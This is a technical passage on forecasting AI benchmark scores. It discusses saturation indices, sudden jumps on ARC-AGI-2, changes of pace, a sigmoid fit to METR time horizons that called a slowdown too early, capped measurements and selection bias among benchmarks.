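Near the ceiling, a forecast can be accurate but almost useless. If the record can only move between 96 and 98%, persistence will have a tiny error, and the record will say little about which model is better. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this loss of information on 60 text benchmarks. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided it by the standard error of that gap to get R, and defined a saturation index:

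S = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. It was at least 0.7 on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 on 14 of those.

The index depends heavily on how the researchers estimated the noise. To stop very large tests from dominating, they replaced the number of questions with its square root. Suppose a 400-question test has a best score of 92% and a fifth-best of 90%. Counting it as 20 questions gives an index of 0.95, while using all 400 gives 0.38. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although their ranking changed little.

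A benchmark's age was a weak guide to whether it was saturated. Among benchmarks released in the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. So a forecaster cannot assume that scores on a new benchmark will have room to rise for several years. When the leading models' scores differ by less than the noise, it is better to end the series and move to a harder benchmark or a general index.

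The saturation index can be high even when scores are far below 100%, because the researchers used the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. For example, five models that all score around 20% can give a high index. Akhtar and her co-authors call this stagnation and point out that a new kind of model can end it.

### Jumps from near the floor

The record on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 72.9% in early February 2026. A persistence forecast made in May would have been about 70 points too low after three quarters, and no plausible smoothing of the raw scores would have done much better. For example, if the record had gained one point in the quarter before May, Holt's method would have forecast about 6%.

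Smoothing assumes that recent changes carry information about the next ones. Near the floor, most of those changes are noise. At a true rate of 3% on a test of 100 questions, the standard error is 1.7 points, more than half of the score itself. Switching to logits makes the forecast extremely sensitive to this noise. The next table extends a logit line from 3% in May 2025, with three invented values for the record one quarter earlier:

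| Earlier record | Gain per quarter in logits | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.42 | 10% |
| 1% | 1.12 | 47% |
| 0.5% | 1.82 | 88% |

On a 100-question test, the first two rows differ by one answer. The actual record lies between the last two forecasts, but nobody could have known in May 2025 which row to trust.

A fitted sigmoid has the same problem, and a further one if its ceiling is unknown. Let the curve be c × σ(at + b), where c is the ceiling and t is time. When scores are close to zero, σ(x) is almost equal to e^x, so the curve is approximately

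e^(at + b + ln c)

Until scores have risen well above the floor, the data can determine only the sum b + ln c, not b and c separately. A curve that levels off at 50% fits as well as one that reaches 100%, provided its halfway point comes ln 2/a earlier.

While the ARC-AGI-2 record rose from 3.0 to 72.9% in nine months, or by 4.5 logits, the record on ECI, a general capability index, rose by only 8 or 9 points in Epoch AI's September 2026 table. That is slightly below its trend of 14 points a year. This suggests that ARC-AGI-2 has a very steep curve, which would explain the jump without a sudden leap in general ability. Its slope is about 0.5 logits per ECI point, compared with 0.21 for the first ARC-AGI, though this is a rough estimate because different systems may have held the ARC-AGI-2 and ECI records. At that slope, a record rises from 20 to 80% in about 5.5 ECI points, or five months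 at the trend rate, so a quarterly series may contain only one or two values from that stretch.

This explanation would have been hard to turn into a forecast. A forecast using the slope of the first ARC-AGI and the usual ECI trend would have given 22% for February 2026, which is better than persistence but still 51 points too low. For a benchmark near its floor, a forecaster should give a wide range based on how fast scores on similar benchmarks rose once they began to improve.

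Jumps also distort later forecasts. Suppose a record stays at 3% for a long time, jumps to 43% and then stays there. With the earlier settings (α = 0.8, β\* = 0.3), the forecast from Holt's method is 40 points too low at the jump, then 1.6, 9.5 and 8.8 points too high over the next three quarters, because the method treats part of the jump as a lasting trend of 9.6 points a quarter. If the forecaster has good reason to think the jump was a single event, such as a change of test software, they can set the level to the new record and restore the old trend.

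### When the pace changes

A change of pace breaks the assumption that the old slope still applies, and it is harder to recognise than a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for one on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from the second version of WeirdML. It compares eight curves, including:

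- a single straight line
- a line with at most one bend, whose date the fitting procedure chooses
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others
- a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at the date t₀.

The researchers ran a rolling-origin backtest, adding one observation at a time. The first fits used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. They had chosen in advance to use the root mean squared error over the next six months as the main result.

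On the first three measures, the two separate lines forecast best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line was best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not focused on training models for WeirdML's setting, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change of pace.

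The researchers repeated the comparison after dropping single observations or blocks of data. On each of the first three measures, several other accelerating curves also performed well, so they could not pin down the growth rate. A six-month test has little power to separate such curves. Suppose the ECI stands at 150 and is rising by 14 points a year, and compare a straight line with a hyperbola that has the same level and slope today but goes to infinity in five years:

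| Time ahead | Straight line | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 157.0 | 157.8 |
| 1 year | 164.0 | 167.5 |
| 2 years | 178.0 | 196.7 |
| 4 years | 206.0 | 430.0 |

The gap at six months is smaller than the uncertainty in most ECI scores.

The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. Epoch AI drew up its list in 2026, when people already knew that reasoning models had improved quickly. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to include a separate line for them.

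Epoch AI's table from September 2026 gives slopes of 14 ECI points a year for the frontier since the first reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The slope of 6 averages two very different years, with the non-reasoning record rising by 0.3 points from March 2023 to February 2024 and by 11.1 points over the following year. Much of the change of pace may therefore have come before reasoning models or independently of them. This fits the bend that Ho and colleagues estimated for April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model.

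Smoothing adapts to such a change gradually. Suppose a record that has long gained 1.5 points a quarter (6 a year) begins to gain 3.5 (14 a year). With the earlier settings, and φ = 0.9 for the damped trend, forecasts for one year ahead would be too low by these amounts:

| Quarters of data since the change | Holt's method | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 points | 10.3 points |
| 1 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
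| 2 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 5.5 |

Holt's method has made about three quarters of the adjustment to its trend after a year. The damped trend also adapts, but its error never disappears. If a record gains d points every quarter, even the next-quarter forecast stays too low by

d/[α + αβ\*φ/(1 − φ)]

This is d/2.96 with these settings, or 1.2 points for a gain of 3.5. Four quarters ahead the shortfall settles at 5.5 points.

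A run of positive errors can be a sign that the pace has changed. If errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that four in a row are all positive is one in sixteen. However, a damped trend will produce such runs whenever scores rise steadily, so the forecaster should check the errors of Holt's method or drift before concluding that the pace has changed. If those are also positive, raising φ or shortening the history will help. But a forecaster who does this after every short run will often be reacting to chance.

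A one-time jump and a faster pace can look the same for a while. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, estimated that the company's own version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could instead suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The results from unreleased models made that reading hard to defend.

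A one-time jump and a change of pace lead to different forecasts. Suppose an index used to gain 10 points a year and gained 19 in the past year. If the extra 9 points were a jump, the forecast for next year is a gain of 10 points, but if the pace has changed, the forecast is 19. A series of public records may not show which is right until months later, because it leaves out models that a company has trained but not released.

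### A slowdown called too early

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's time horizons might soon stop growing. They fitted a sigmoid with an unknown ceiling to the estimates for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, was 6 June 2025.

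The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve. These appear to be in squared minutes, which would make the typical errors about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison favours the sigmoid because its three parameters were fitted to the same data used to measure the error, while METR fitted its curve's two parameters to the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and her co-authors acknowledge both points and say the comparison is not fair.

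The choice of scale probably matters most. On the raw scale, a 10% miss adds 0.16 to the sum of squared errors for a 4-minute horizon like GPT-4's, but 188 for the 137 minutes that METR originally estimated for GPT-5. The curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and over such a short period nearly any smooth growth is close to a straight line. The middle of a sigmoid is also nearly straight, so the fit placed those models there.

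The researchers also offered a reason to expect a slowdown. In their second model, the time horizon is the product of a base-model factor and a reasoning factor, each of which follows its own sigmoid. They put the inflection point of the base-model factor in November 2024 and that of the reasoning factor in June 2026. If several such technologies arrive one after another, the product of their factors can grow roughly exponentially for years, then flatten once the last has matured, unless there is another breakthrough.

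In the simplified version Ge and colleagues analyse mathematically, the growth rate of the logarithm is the sum of one term per technology, and each term only falls over time. Growth can therefore speed up only when a new technology joins the product. METR's doubling time became shorter after 2024. In their fitted model, this results from the arrival of reasoning. Forecasting with such a model requires predicting whether and when the next technology will arrive, which Ge and colleagues leave to experts in the field.

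Later measurements contradicted the fitted sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two months after the fitted curve's inflection point. If the curve passed close to GPT-5's 137 minutes, its ceiling was therefore at most about four and a half hours. METR had already estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, though with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* dates these two estimates to 20 February 2026, two weeks after the preprint, and 8 May. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

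Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the case to argue that growth must end eventually, but not at the moment someone happens to fit a curve. It compares the paper with official forecasts of solar power, which predicted a levelling-off year after year while deployment kept growing. Those forecasts were all too low, as forecasts from a heavily damped trend are when a record keeps rising.

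The essay proposes Lindy's law as a default for a trend that nobody understands, meaning that it will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the version behind the essay's figures, a trend of age A lasts at least s more years with probability

A/(A + s)

For a trend that began in 2019 this is 7/9 for two more years, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22%.

The rule also gives a possible value for the damping parameter φ, which can be read as the chance that a trend lasts one more step. A trend that has lasted 28 quarters has a 28/29 chance of lasting another, so φ would be about 0.97. But the faster pace since September 2024 had lasted only about eight quarters by autumn 2026, so φ would be 8/9, or about 0.89. The rule provides no way to choose between these trends, and one-year forecasts for the ECI differed by several points over that range of φ.

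METR gives a more general reason to avoid logistic fits. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can change the estimated ceiling a lot. Benchmarks near their floor have the same problem.

The failed fit does not show that the exponential will continue. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. That forecast rests on a checkable cause rather than on the shape of the curve. A later version of *Position*, by Ge and colleagues, keeps the original claim but also calls for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts. A simple test would have been to record both curves' forecasts for the next three models before METR measured them.

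### When the measuring instrument runs out

In the same update that added Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. After that, a flat series could mean either that progress had slowed or that the tasks were too short.

Recording every higher value as 16 hours would create a false plateau. If the true horizon were 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours in successive periods, the recorded values would be 4, 8, 16 and 16. The average growth would fall from one doubling per period to two thirds of a doubling, and a method that weights recent changes heavily would forecast almost no growth. A capped value is better treated as a lower bound. In a likelihood fit, the forecaster replaces the probability density at 16 hours with the probability of any value above 16 hours. For example, if the model predicts 20 hours with a standard deviation of 0.5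 on the natural log scale, that probability is 67%.

Measurements below the limit are also rough. According to a January 2026 note on limitations by one of the time-horizon study's main authors (METR, 2026), the error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models because few long tasks were available. The logistic curve used for each estimate can add more error. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had an estimated 50% horizon of only 59 minutes. Its failure on every task lasting two to four hours lowered the whole curve.

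The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the 228 tasks had no valid human measurement, so METR used an expert's estimate. They also let the data determine how difficulty for AI depends on human time, whereas METR's method assumes a straight line on the log scale. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving series of models would pass through the lower range quickly, which a forecaster could mistake for a change of pace. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth is exponential.

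The growth rate seems more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, treating the human times as uncertain, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 (1.2 doublings) either way. The date when the horizon reaches a given length would then move by about eight months if the doubling time is seven months, or about three and a half months if it is 89 days.

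In November 2026 METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tasks extend the range of the measurements but also start a new version of the series. When METR last changed its tasks, in Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available (METR, 2026), so only those 14 could be used to link the old series to version 1.1.

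### Which benchmarks enter the sample

A forecaster who estimates a typical growth rate from many benchmarks does not have a fair sample, because researchers launch benchmarks when they are hard for current models and stop reporting them when scores are close together at the top. The METR author acknowledges that benchmark developers, including his own team, mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years.

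If a benchmark's tasks are chosen because a model failed them, that model's score can rise later even though the model hasn't improved. Suppose a developer tries a model once on 1,000 candidate questions. It can never solve 800 of them, and it solves each of the other 200 half of the time. The developer removes the 100 or so it solved, leaving 900 on which it scores zero. On a second attempt, the same model will solve about 50 of those and score 5.6%. Forecasters should therefore give little weight to the first rise in a new series, unless the developer retested the old models after choosing the questions.

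The loss of benchmarks at the top has a larger effect on the estimated pace. If a record rises at a constant rate in logits, its average yearly gain in score between 10% and 90% is about 1.7 times the average between 1% and 99%. Estimates from a sample mostly of benchmarks in the middle of their range will therefore be too fast for those at either end. Damping will also look less useful than it is, because the sample leaves out the part where scores flatten.

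Published collections are also selective. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 developer documents but kept only those that appeared in at least five documents, and every benchmark in their study needed a reasonably current leaderboard. These rules exclude many benchmarks that developers tried briefly and abandoned. In Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, only 42% of the cells have a score, because early models lack results on new benchmarks and later models lack them on old ones. An average across the available benchmarks can therefore rise or fall just because the mix of benchmarks has changed.

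Selection by subject is harder to correct. Three of Epoch AI's four measures showed faster progress, but they are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the results. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this kind of selection makes benchmark forecasts far too optimistic about real work. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks completed at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. METR's November update also points to a gap between benchmarks and real work, since models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. OpenAI's data cover only a few months at one company, but they are a good reason not to apply a growth rate from automatically marked tests to work that needs human judgement.

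Forecasters can reduce the other biases by choosing benchmarks at launch and, as in a backtest, keeping those that developers later abandon. If it is too late to do that, they can compare benchmarks at the same stage. For example, to forecast a new benchmark with scores now below 5%, they can use only past series that started below 5%.
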